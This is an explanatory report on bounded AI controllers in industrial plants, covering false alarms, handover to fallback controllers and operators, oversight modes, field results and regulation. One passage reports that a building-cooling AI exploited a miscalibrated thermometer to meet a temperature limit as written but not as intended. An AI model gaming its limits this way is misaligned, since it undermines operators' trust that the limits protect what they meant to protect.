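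None of these tests had a learned controller in charge, although such a controller's actions affect the data that the detector receives. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested that case with a simulated lunar lander. With each detector set to catch 95% of abnormal readings, the best one, which used prediction error, also flagged 38% of normal readings on average, and the Mahalanobis distance flagged 74%. At its own stricter threshold, the prediction-error detector took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. A chemical plant differs from a lander, but false-alarm rates this high would be unusable in either.

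### Why most alarms are false

Even a far better detector would mostly give false alarms. Suppose one checks the reactor every five minutes, which makes 105,120 checks a year. It gives a false alarm on 0.1% of them. Conditions really leave the validated range four times a year, and the detector catches 95% of those departures:

false alarms = 105,120 × 0.001 ≈ 105

true alarms = 4 × 0.95 = 3.8

share of alarms that are true = 3.8 / (3.8 + 105) ≈ 3.5%

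The operator gets about 28 false alarms for every true one. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 3.7%, because all the false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 27%. Checking every 30 seconds at the original false-alarm rate would lower it to 0.4%.

Requiring two alarms in a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because many have causes that last, such as an unusual delivery of feed. If half of them continue into the next check, about 53 false alarms a year remain, and only 7% of alarms are true. If they were independent, two false alarms would occur in a row about once in ten years.

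The effect of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. If an alarm switches the reactor to its basic controller, the AI can restart only after 30 minutes of steady running. With 105 false alarms a year, the AI would be off for about 53 hours, or 0.6% of the time. If each alarm stopped the reactor and a restart took twelve hours, the plant would lose 1,260 hours, or 14% of the year. A sensitive detector should therefore trigger a response that causes little downtime, and only a reliable signal, such as the trip, should stop the plant.

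The response can also be gradual. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, a trade-press opinion piece, recommends reducing an AI's authority automatically as uncertainty rises. The reactor's AI might first lose half its set-point range, then be limited to giving advice, and finally switch off.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

The reactor's AI changes only set points, so the basic controller is already running when the AI stops. Engineers still have to decide which set point the controller should then use. Keeping the AI's last value avoids a jump, but that value may have caused the handover. Returning slowly to a temperature chosen in advance, such as 160 °C, is usually safer.

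The handover is harder if the AI has been moving the valve directly. Suppose the AI holds the valve at 43% while a standby PID controller keeps accumulating an error it can't correct, and its output reaches 60%. Switching over would open the valve by 17 percentage points. At 1 °C per percentage point, that could take a vessel from 160 °C to its trip at 177 °C before the controller corrected the valve position.

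Engineers prevent this with "bumpless transfer". At the moment of handover, they set the controller's accumulated term so that its output matches the present valve position:

accumulated term = present valve position − the other two terms

If the terms for the present error and its rate of change add up to 6%, the accumulated term starts at 37%, so the valve stays at 43%. The controller makes its corrections from there. Bumpless transfer is the wrong choice when the AI's last command is dangerous, because it would preserve that command. In that case the safety filter has to override the command abruptly.

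A fallback controller can also be outside its tested conditions. If a new catalyst doubles the effect of the steam valve, a controller tuned for the old catalyst will overcorrect, and the temperature may start to swing. Engineers need to test the fallback in the conditions likely to trigger the handover, not only in normal running.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) makes part of the decision earlier, by determining after training whether a learned controller may run at all or whether the plant should stay with a PID or predictive controller. One of its main measures is the "false-go" rate, or how often it wrongly clears a controller to run. The researchers tested it on a simulated papermaking plant and on the Tennessee Eastman process, so its error rate in a working plant is unknown.

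### When stopping is not safe

The reactor can stop if its heat and feed both shut off, but some processes cannot simply be shut off. An electricity grid must match supply and demand continuously. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after a shutdown and needs cooling, and molten glass solidifies in its furnace if the heating stops.

The fallback for these processes has to keep them running at a lower load, with wider margins and enough reserve power or cooling to last until people find the cause. The conventional optimiser in the electricity study is a fallback of this kind. It keeps the network supplied and enforces the limits in its model, but plans only one step ahead. It also works from the measured state of the network, so if false sensor data triggered the handover, it may receive the same false data.

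### Handing over to a person

An operator needs time to understand a plant before controlling it. Suppose the reactor is at 168 °C and warming by 0.5 °C a minute, which leaves 18 minutes before the trip at 177 °C. If the detector takes 5 minutes to raise an alarm, the operator takes 15 to work out what is wrong, and the reactor takes 10 to respond, the total is 30 minutes, so the trip will act first. The first fallback for this reactor therefore has to be an automatic controller, which holds the temperature until a person can take over as the second fallback.

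The 15 minutes is not excessive. Bainbridge reported that process operators arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called to an alarm does not have that time to prepare.

Response times vary widely between people. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and drivers who had been reading took longer. Taking hold of a steering wheel is much simpler than diagnosing a problem in a reactor, but in both cases a handover designed for the average person will fail with slower people.

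Good information can shorten the delay. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of AI systems. It covers whether people can observe the system, how control passes to them and how the system reacts to uncertainty. On the reactor, the alarm could show which condition has changed, what the AI did in the past hour and which controller is now in charge.

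### Four ways of sharing control

Sharma and Pursiainen set out four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure. The last column applies them to the reactor.

| Mode | The person's part | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | No routine part | Tasks too fast for people, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds | The trip, which contains no AI, already works this way |
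| Human on the loop | Supervises and can interrupt | Steady running, predictive maintenance | The AI moves the set point and the operator can switch it off |
| Human in the loop | Must approve each action | Restoring service and other decisions with serious consequences | The AI proposes a restart after a trip and the operator decides |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and unexpected events | Engineers write the limits and decide what to do about a new catalyst |

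A plant can use the modes side by side and switch between them. The important boundary is between "on the loop", where the AI's action goes ahead unless the operator intervenes, and "in the loop", where it goes ahead only if the operator approves it.

The scheme is a reasoned proposal with no experimental support. It has people handle crises, even though Sharma and Pursiainen accept that stress and overload impair human judgement. "Human in command" is less of an alternative than the table suggests, because people set the limits for every bounded system, whatever the operator's role.

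Approval can become a formality as well. The reactor's AI may make up to 12 moves in an eight-hour shift, and an operator could check each one. A site with 40 such systems would produce up to 480 approval requests a shift, or one a minute. Manufacturing Today argues that people who have approved hundreds of good recommendations stop examining them, and that owners should reserve approval for unusual or serious decisions.

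### Can people still take over?

Bainbridge argued mainly that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst. Designers automate the routine work and ask the operator to watch for rare failures, although people struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little happens. The operator must take over when something has gone wrong, with skills that have faded from lack of use.

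Later experiments support much of this. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation stayed at one level of reliability, whether high or low, missed many more of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well. That is encouraging for a plant that can have an operator do nothing but watch one screen, but control-room staff usually have other work.

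The evidence on skill loss is more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. A plant operator taking over from an AI mostly needs those diagnostic skills, because the basic controller can still move the valves.

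Evidence from colonoscopy suggests that doctors can lose skill within months of starting to use AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

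Defenders of human oversight reply that operators can keep their skills through training and regular manual running, and there is experimental support for this. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) describes an experiment that returned an automated task to people for ten minutes in the middle of a simulation. Afterwards, these people detected significantly more automation failures than those who had never had manual control. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. But she also pointed out that nobody can simulate the unknown faults that operators are there to handle.

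Manual running loses some of the output that justified the AI, and owners will be tempted to cut it back when the AI performs well. If the reactor ran without its AI for one shift a week and had five crews, each crew would practise about once every five weeks. The 1996 experiment covered only a few half-hour sessions, so the owners can't judge from it whether that is often enough. To find out, they would have to run unannounced drills and time how long each crew takes to diagnose a fault after the AI switches off.

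## What bounded systems have achieved in working plants

Companies have published savings of about 5% to 40% from AI on cooling plants, distillation columns and a gas-treatment unit. The figures are hard to compare because each company measured a different quantity against a different baseline.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended cooling settings to Google's operators. The operators learned from it, for example, that spreading the load over more machines saves energy, but they found entering its recommendations too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe its successor, which directly controls cooling in several data centres.

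Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and any that would break the operators' limits, then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. A local control system at the data centre checks that action against its own limits, as a second check in case the cloud software is faulty. If the AI breaks a limit or an operator switches it off, the site reverts to its older rules.

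Google deliberately restricted its cooling AI to a narrower operating range than it might have, which gave up some of the possible savings. Even so, savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These percentages refer to the electricity needed to remove a fixed amount of heat and exclude the electricity used by the servers. If cooling took a tenth of a site's power, a 30% saving on cooling would cut the site's total by 3%.

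Google compared the data centres' performance under the AI with their performance before its introduction. The published graph shows a running twelve-month figure, which should even out seasonal differences, but repairs and new equipment can also change efficiency from one year to the next. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth in savings to more training data, which rose from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. That is plausible, but they do not compare the results with periods when the AI was off.

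Google and DeepMind later ran a much better test with Trane, which supplies building control systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how an AI helped control the cooling plants of a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane's conventional controller normally set the equipment's targets by fixed rules. The AI could set 12 of these targets, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. Simple rules still decided how many chillers ran, because a chiller could start or stop only once every two hours and the AI's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

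The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Software can guarantee a limit on actions by never sending a command that breaks it. Whether the water will stay cold enough is only a prediction, so ten neural networks made it, and an action passed only if:

average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is 45 °F (7.2 °C) and the networks' average prediction is 44.5 °F. The action passes if the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.3 °F and fails if it is 0.8 °F, so the AI needs a wider margin when its networks disagree. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day, the AI also chose a promising action with an uncertain effect to learn from the result. In an office or a shop, a mistake would probably just make the air too warm, but the owner of a chemical reactor would have far more reason to refuse such experiments.

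The AI and Trane's controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, so that differences in weather would not skew the result. Over about three months at each site, the plant used roughly 9% less energy under the AI at one and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trial, which made it a strong baseline. The AI saved least in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran close to capacity and the AI had fewer ways to run it.

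The AI broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the old controller did, partly because some of those limits were too tight for either of them. The building managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. When limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, it handed control back to Trane's rules. It also gave up control if it exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, and a person then had to switch it on again. The engineers relaxed some of the AI's limits because they ruled out useful actions that the old controller was taking.

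An early version of the model had a fault that ordinary accuracy tests missed. Trane's controller had rarely varied many of its settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from weather and load and ignored the settings. The predictions were accurate, but they gave the AI no basis for choosing between actions. Engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as they expected.

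The AI also learned to work around a badly calibrated thermometer. The thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F, so the AI set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main pipe to exactly 45 °F. This saved energy and kept to the limit as written, but the correction was right only if the main pipe's thermometer was accurate.

### From a distillation column to a gas plant

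ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company whose business belonged to JSR until April 2022, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi. A distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point, purifies the butadiene. Operators had to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. The weather kept disturbing this balance, so they adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Neither PID control nor the plant's more advanced model-based control had been able to automate this work.

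The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller for the two valves on a simulator based on the plant's design. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked the controller's decisions against live data and past records, including records from periods when something had gone wrong. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's proposed valve settings and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. The AI took direct control only after those six months.

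This AI sets the valves directly, whereas the cooling systems leave that to existing controllers. Learned controllers rarely have such direct control, although this one replaced manual adjustments rather than a working basic controller. Fixed rules limit its commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can stop it and return to normal control.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 840 hours without a break. An ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global said that nobody took over manually and that all the product met its specification. Yokogawa's summary at the time made the slightly weaker claim that "basically, no human intervention was required." In Yokogawa's customer case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during those weeks to ask whether they could stop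 the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls suggest that the operators were watching closely and felt they needed permission to intervene.

After a maintenance shutdown, the AI ran the column for most of another year, in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS then formally adopted it. The adoption notice, Yokogawa (2023), reports a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% refers to the steam operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was 10 tonnes out of a column's total of 100, the saving would be 4 tonnes, or 4% of the total. The company doesn't give the real proportion. The case study and Control Global both repeat the 40% without the footnote, so readers could easily mistake it for a cut in the column's total steam use.

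Yokogawa's publications also leave it unclear how well the AI works after changes to the plant. According to the adoption notice, the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. But the case study describes a new version that went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first trial. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the trial is weaker evidence that a model can keep working after a modification without retraining.

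By 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, and the ENEOS manager reported no model-related problems. This is the longest record for a learned controller in these plants. The record covers only one column, although staff had hoped to extend the method to the polymerisation plant downstream, which they expected to be difficult.

Yokogawa has since used the same learning algorithm on a larger and more hazardous process. Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia removes acid gases from natural gas, mainly carbon dioxide and highly poisonous hydrogen sulphide. An amine solution absorbs these gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents now control the core of this process. These agents are separate learned controllers, not systems built on language models.

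Yokogawa again trained the AI on a simulator and then introduced it in three phases, section by section. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade article, adds that engineers tested how the AI behaved near its limits and that the plant's safety and interlock functions stayed intact. Yokogawa reports 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions. It calls these initial results and says a detailed evaluation is under way. It doesn't give the baseline period, the earlier number of interventions, or the valves and set points the AI may change.

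The saving may also have a drawback that the announcement leaves out. If it comes from circulating less amine, the plant has less spare capacity to absorb a sudden rise in hydrogen sulphide. That could be acceptable if operators had been circulating far more than they needed. To judge this, an outsider would need the hydrogen sulphide content of the treated gas, especially on days when the incoming gas contained unusually high levels of it.

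Engineer Live also says the AI can adapt to situations outside its training. Yokogawa's own definition of autonomous control AI includes this ability only "to a certain extent". Neither source gives test results for such situations, so the claim does not justify widening the range of conditions the AI is validated for.

### Systems that only advise

Evonik Oxeno, a German maker of chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, has reported savings from using AI models that advise operators but do not control the plant. Its engineers trained the models on the results of more than a million simulations, combined with equations for the underlying chemistry and physics. When the feed changes, the models can recommend operating conditions within seconds, whereas a full simulation takes much longer. Operators see the recommendations on a dashboard and decide what to do.

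Chemical Processing reported in November 2026 that one distillation process had used an average of 6% less steam a day since the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, with the product still within specification. The figure comes from a paper by Evonik's own researchers. It compares steam use before and after the dashboard, so part of the change may have other causes, such as a different feed or greater attention to steam use once it was displayed.

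The steam savings reported for closed-loop control at ENEOS (40%) and for advice at Evonik (6%) aren't directly comparable. Evonik's figure covers the daily steam consumption of the process, while the ENEOS figure covers only the steam for holding the level. If that was 15% of the column's steam, a 40% cut would also save 6% of the total. The published numbers therefore don't show how much a plant gains by letting the AI act on its own. The clearest benefit of direct control in these cases is less work for people, which is what Google's operators asked for.

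Evonik is developing a way to transfer the models' results automatically to its plant control systems. It has also started a pilot in Singapore with the industrial AI company Imubit to estimate how long a catalyst will last and to compare operating strategies. Evonik and Imubit (2026) say that the AI will only advise, that they will establish a performance baseline during the pilot, and that they will review the results before any decision on deployment. Agreeing on a baseline and a way of measuring results makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

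Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant warns operators of alarms before they happen. Honeywell (2025) reported that in a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, the assistant forecast five potential events on a coking unit, which turns heavy oil residue into lighter products and solid coke. The warnings came an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. When Honeywell released the product in April 2026, Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gave an average warning time of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies.

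Extra minutes are valuable to an operator, but five correct forecasts are little evidence of the assistant's accuracy. If it gave ten warnings, half were right, but if it gave 500, only 1% were. Honeywell does not report how many warnings were false or how many alarms came without a warning.

Warnings are also hard to score once operators act on them. If an operator lowers the feed rate after a warning and no alarm follows, it is unclear whether the operator prevented the alarm or the warning was wrong. A plant can avoid this problem by first running the assistant for a few months without showing operators its forecasts, then comparing the forecasts with the alarms that occurred.

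### How good the evidence is

The table leaves out Evonik's Singapore pilot, which has no results yet.

| System | Compared with | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Same sites before the AI | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | Google and DeepMind |
| Two commercial buildings | Tuned conventional controller on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
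| ENEOS column | Manual control | 40% less of the steam for holding the level | ENEOS and Yokogawa |
| Fadhili gas plant | Not stated | 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Aramco and Yokogawa |
| Evonik Oxeno distillation | Same process before the dashboard | 6% less steam a day | Evonik |
| Honeywell assistant at Port Arthur | No comparison | Five events forecast, 12 minutes ahead on average | Honeywell and TotalEnergies |

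The system's owner or supplier reported every result in the table. Companies have reason to present their products well, but they also have the data, and the plants have their own reasons to want accurate steam and power figures. The building trials are the most convincing because their method would have revealed a system that saved nothing. Their developers are also the only ones who describe their mistakes at length.

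*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026), an outside assessment by an economist at Georgetown University, reviews uses of reinforcement learning in several industries, including taxi dispatch and online advertising. Rawat looks for documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what guardrails and fallbacks it had, and how people measured its effect. Few cases have it, because many papers that claim a "real-world" application report only simulations or tests on old data. The building trials do, though Rawat classes them as two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment. The survey assesses published documents, so it doesn't replace an independent measurement at a plant.

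Rawat doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, some of whom work for the same companies, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The label matters when comparing algorithms but makes little difference to the case for bounded operation, since the system chose its actions with learned models and worked inside the same limits either way.

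Rawat also finds that careful measurements typically show gains of one or two per cent over an established method. Savings of 9% and 13% are well above that, and still larger figures with weaker baselines deserve more scepticism. Some of the difference may be real, because an established pricing or dispatch system may have had years of tuning against live data, while a cooling plant often runs on coarse rules that leave more room for improvement.

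Failures are much harder to find than successes because chemical companies publish very little about projects they have abandoned. This can make even honest results misleading. Suppose twenty plants try a system that saves nothing, and each measures its savings with a random error whose standard deviation is 3 percentage points. On average, the best result will be a saving of about 5.6%. If only that plant issues a press release, the system looks like a success. Random error of this size couldn't produce Google's 30%, but it could produce a figure of 5 or 6%.

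There is also little information on how often operators or automatic checks switch these systems off. An AI that saves 10% while it runs, but is off 40% of the time, saves only 6% overall if energy use is steady. The closest thing to a published override rate is the report of no manual takeovers in the first 840 hours at ENEOS. The manager's statement about the four years since covers only model-related problems, not stops with other causes, such as a failed sensor or a lost connection.

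The most useful safety figure would be the number of trips and high alarms before and after the AI took over, because an AI can save money while raising the demand on the trips. None of these companies has published that count alongside its savings, although ENEOS and Aramco both report steadier operation.

### What happens in an upset

The processes under direct AI control are cooling, distillation and gas treatment, which engineers have understood for decades. All three have plenty of sensors and a goal that is easy to express as a number, and a controller that acts every few minutes can keep up with them. None involves a reactor that could run away. Evonik applies its models to a chemical reaction that joins butene molecules into larger ones, but operators make the decisions there.

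Within these processes, the AI has handled ordinary disturbances. The ENEOS controller handled summer, winter and daily changes in the column's feed, and the building systems handled drifting sensors and changing numbers of occupants. The published results include almost nothing about rarer events, such as a pump failure, a sudden loss of steam or a feed far outside its normal range. Yokogawa checked the ENEOS controller against records of past problems but hasn't published the results.

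Because a bounded AI system hands back control when conditions become difficult, its record comes mostly from easy hours, and there is little evidence of how it would handle the hard ones. If an AI runs a plant for 8,000 hours a year and the conventional controller takes the worst 760, a perfect record for the AI may mean only that the handovers worked. Reliable handovers are a real achievement and what owners should want, but they don't show that the AI could have managed the other 760 hours.

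In the building trials, Luo and colleagues left the two hours after each handover out of their energy measurements because the effects of one controller's decisions could carry over to the next. This is a sound way to measure energy, but it can hide safety problems. If an AI leaves a plant in a poor state when it gives up control, the trouble would appear in those two hours.

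## Why the limits keep use in safety-critical settings narrow

Learned controllers now run cooling plants, a distillation column and a gas-treatment unit, but very few run equipment where one bad decision could kill people. An owner who wants to widen an AI's limits has to show how rarely it fails, but operating experience builds up far too slowly to show this.

### How long a test would have to run

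Suppose an AI makes dangerous errors at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ need a long run. It must be so long that an AI failing at rate λ would get through it without an error at most one time in twenty:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 3/λ (approximately)

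The AI must run for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous error to show that its rate is below one in 100,000 hours. That rate is only HSE's limit for an unrated control system. If the AI makes one dangerous error during the test, the test must last about 54 years.

| Rate to show | Where the figure comes from | Error-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 280 hours | What the ENEOS run can support | 840 hours |
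| 1 in 100,000 hours | HSE's limit for an unrated control system | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | Strict end of SIL 2 in continuous use | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | Usual aviation target for a failure that would destroy an airliner | 340,000 years |

The faultless 840 hours at ENEOS therefore rule out only an AI that fails more often than about once in twelve days. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who knows only how long a program has run without failing should give it about even odds of running that long again without a failure.

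The formula also assumes that test conditions match later use, that testers notice every dangerous error, and that the AI doesn't change. The invented reactor's six-month test lasted about 4,400 hours, which supports a claim of an error rate below one every two months. That claim covers only steady running with the old catalyst.

Running many copies of a system at once shortens the time needed to show that it is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would take over twelve years, but a company with thousands of similar cars can cover that distance much sooner. Chemical plants rarely have this advantage, because two reactors of the same design can differ in their valves, feed and history.

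For decades, safety engineers have estimated valve failure rates from thousands of similar valves in service, and for conventional software they have relied mostly on rules for writing and reviewing it. They can't rely on either method for a neural network, because each network is new and the software rules fit it badly.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run a thousand copies of the reactor, each at a hundred times real speed, and finish 300,000 hours of operation in three hours. But those hours are evidence about the simulated reactor, which may differ from the real one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would make the AI fail once in 1,000 hours on the real plant. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.001 failures per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours, to the expected failure rate, and more simulated hours won't reduce it.

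Simulation is much more useful for rare events that engineers already know about. If the feed pump fails once in ten years, running the plant provides almost no evidence of how the AI responds. To show that pump failures lead to a dangerous AI error less than once in 1,000 years, engineers must show that the AI mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 of them. About 300 simulated failures without an error would be enough, if they represent the ways the pump really fails. The plant would take 3,000 years to produce that many failures.

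CISA and its partners recommend moving from quick, rough tests to more realistic ones, including tests in which real control hardware runs against a simulated process. They recommend putting the AI into the plant only after these tests, and then testing it further there. Each stage can reveal faults that the previous one left out, such as network delays, but no stage can test for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

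### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification tries to prove a property for every possible input in a range, so it doesn't depend on hours of testing. The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its advice filled a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks, then had to ask whether the networks ever give dangerous advice that the table would not.

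*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for checking properties of neural networks, tested on networks with 300 units each. Each unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise, so a brute-force check could involve up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. The method treats the network as a set of equations and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. They also found counterexamples to some properties, while checks of others ran out of time.

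Verification tools have improved a great deal since. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the leading tools settled nearly all the standard ACAS Xu questions within a limit of about two minutes each. They also handled far larger networks, but mostly for narrower questions, such as whether a tiny change to an image can change its label.

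A neural network can be proven to satisfy many separate rules about single pieces of advice and still fail to keep aircraft apart. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the prototype networks together with the aircraft's motion. They found situations that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder flying straight.

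A network that chooses the reactor's set point would be small by these standards, and engineers could probably prove that it never raises the set point when the temperature is above 170 °C. A safety filter can guarantee the same thing with a line of code, so the proof adds little protection, although it shows that the filter won't keep interrupting the AI. Both methods need someone to write the rule first. For a camera system that detects people, no one can define a person in terms of pixels, so engineers have no complete rule to prove.

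Verification can replace testing for checking whether a network obeys a written rule, but the owner still needs evidence that the sensor readings are correct, that the plant behaves as the model assumes and that the list of rules is complete. Much of that evidence has to come from operating the plant.

### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

Regulators and government agencies have responded to the lack of proof mainly by asking for human oversight and fallbacks. In guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partners advise owners of critical infrastructure to limit AI's control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when an AI influences control directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also want owners to set thresholds for returning a plant to conventional automation, for example when the AI's performance drops too far.

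Their firmest advice is that language models, which can invent plausible but false information, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also ask owners to check whether an established tool would do the job before choosing AI. NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the partners, summarizes this advice as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

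The guidance is voluntary, and "limit" is weaker than "forbid", so the controller at ENEOS would not break any rule in it. But an owner planning a similar controller would be departing from the advice of nine agencies in seven countries and would have to explain why to an insurer or a board. Having a person approve each action helps only where there is time to do so, as there is when running a distillation column but not when balancing a grid.

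The agencies have not replaced this guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, written after 29 September 2026, still lists it among current federal efforts, next to newer NSA advice on verifying every user and device in a plant's network. In May 2026, six of the nine agencies published guidance on AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of the six, tells organisations to introduce agents in steps and confine them to low-risk tasks.

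### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further because it is binding. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, it treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, but the supplier must document the system, show that it is robust, design it so that people can oversee it, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. For infrastructure, the supplier normally checks its own compliance, without an outside body.

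These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

The Act's list of infrastructure does not include chemical reactors. Even for a waterworks or a power station, it isn't obvious which AI systems count as safety components. The Act's definition includes parts whose failure would endanger people or property. A supplier could argue that an optimiser protected by independent trips endangers nobody when it fails. A regulator could reply that the optimiser changes how often the trips have to act, as it did on the reactor. If the supplier's argument prevails, tight limits and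 separate protection would exempt a system from most of the Act's duties, giving owners a strong reason to keep the limits.

### Aviation and nuclear regulators

Aviation has the most demanding failure targets, and EASA has so far kept learned components out of the most critical functions. Aircraft engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would at first accept no learned components at level A or B, and no models that find patterns in unlabelled data above level D. It said this was because developers do not yet have an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives. It promised to revisit the restriction as experience grows.

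The binding rules are not yet in place. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, a drone-industry news site, the specifications cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal will fit them into the rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, EASA's responses were pending, and the second proposal was still to come.

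The first proposal leaves out reinforcement learning, the method behind the ENEOS controller. EASA (2026) covered it in June in a draft third issue of its concept paper, which also covers "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be elsewhere or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. A learned controller like ENEOS's would therefore have only draft guidance to follow in an aircraft.

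EASA trusts human supervision less than the cybersecurity agencies do. In a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. This is a better question than whether a human is in the loop, because people are slow to take over from automation. An operator with an approval button is nominally in the loop even with only ten seconds to understand a fault that takes fifteen minutes to diagnose.

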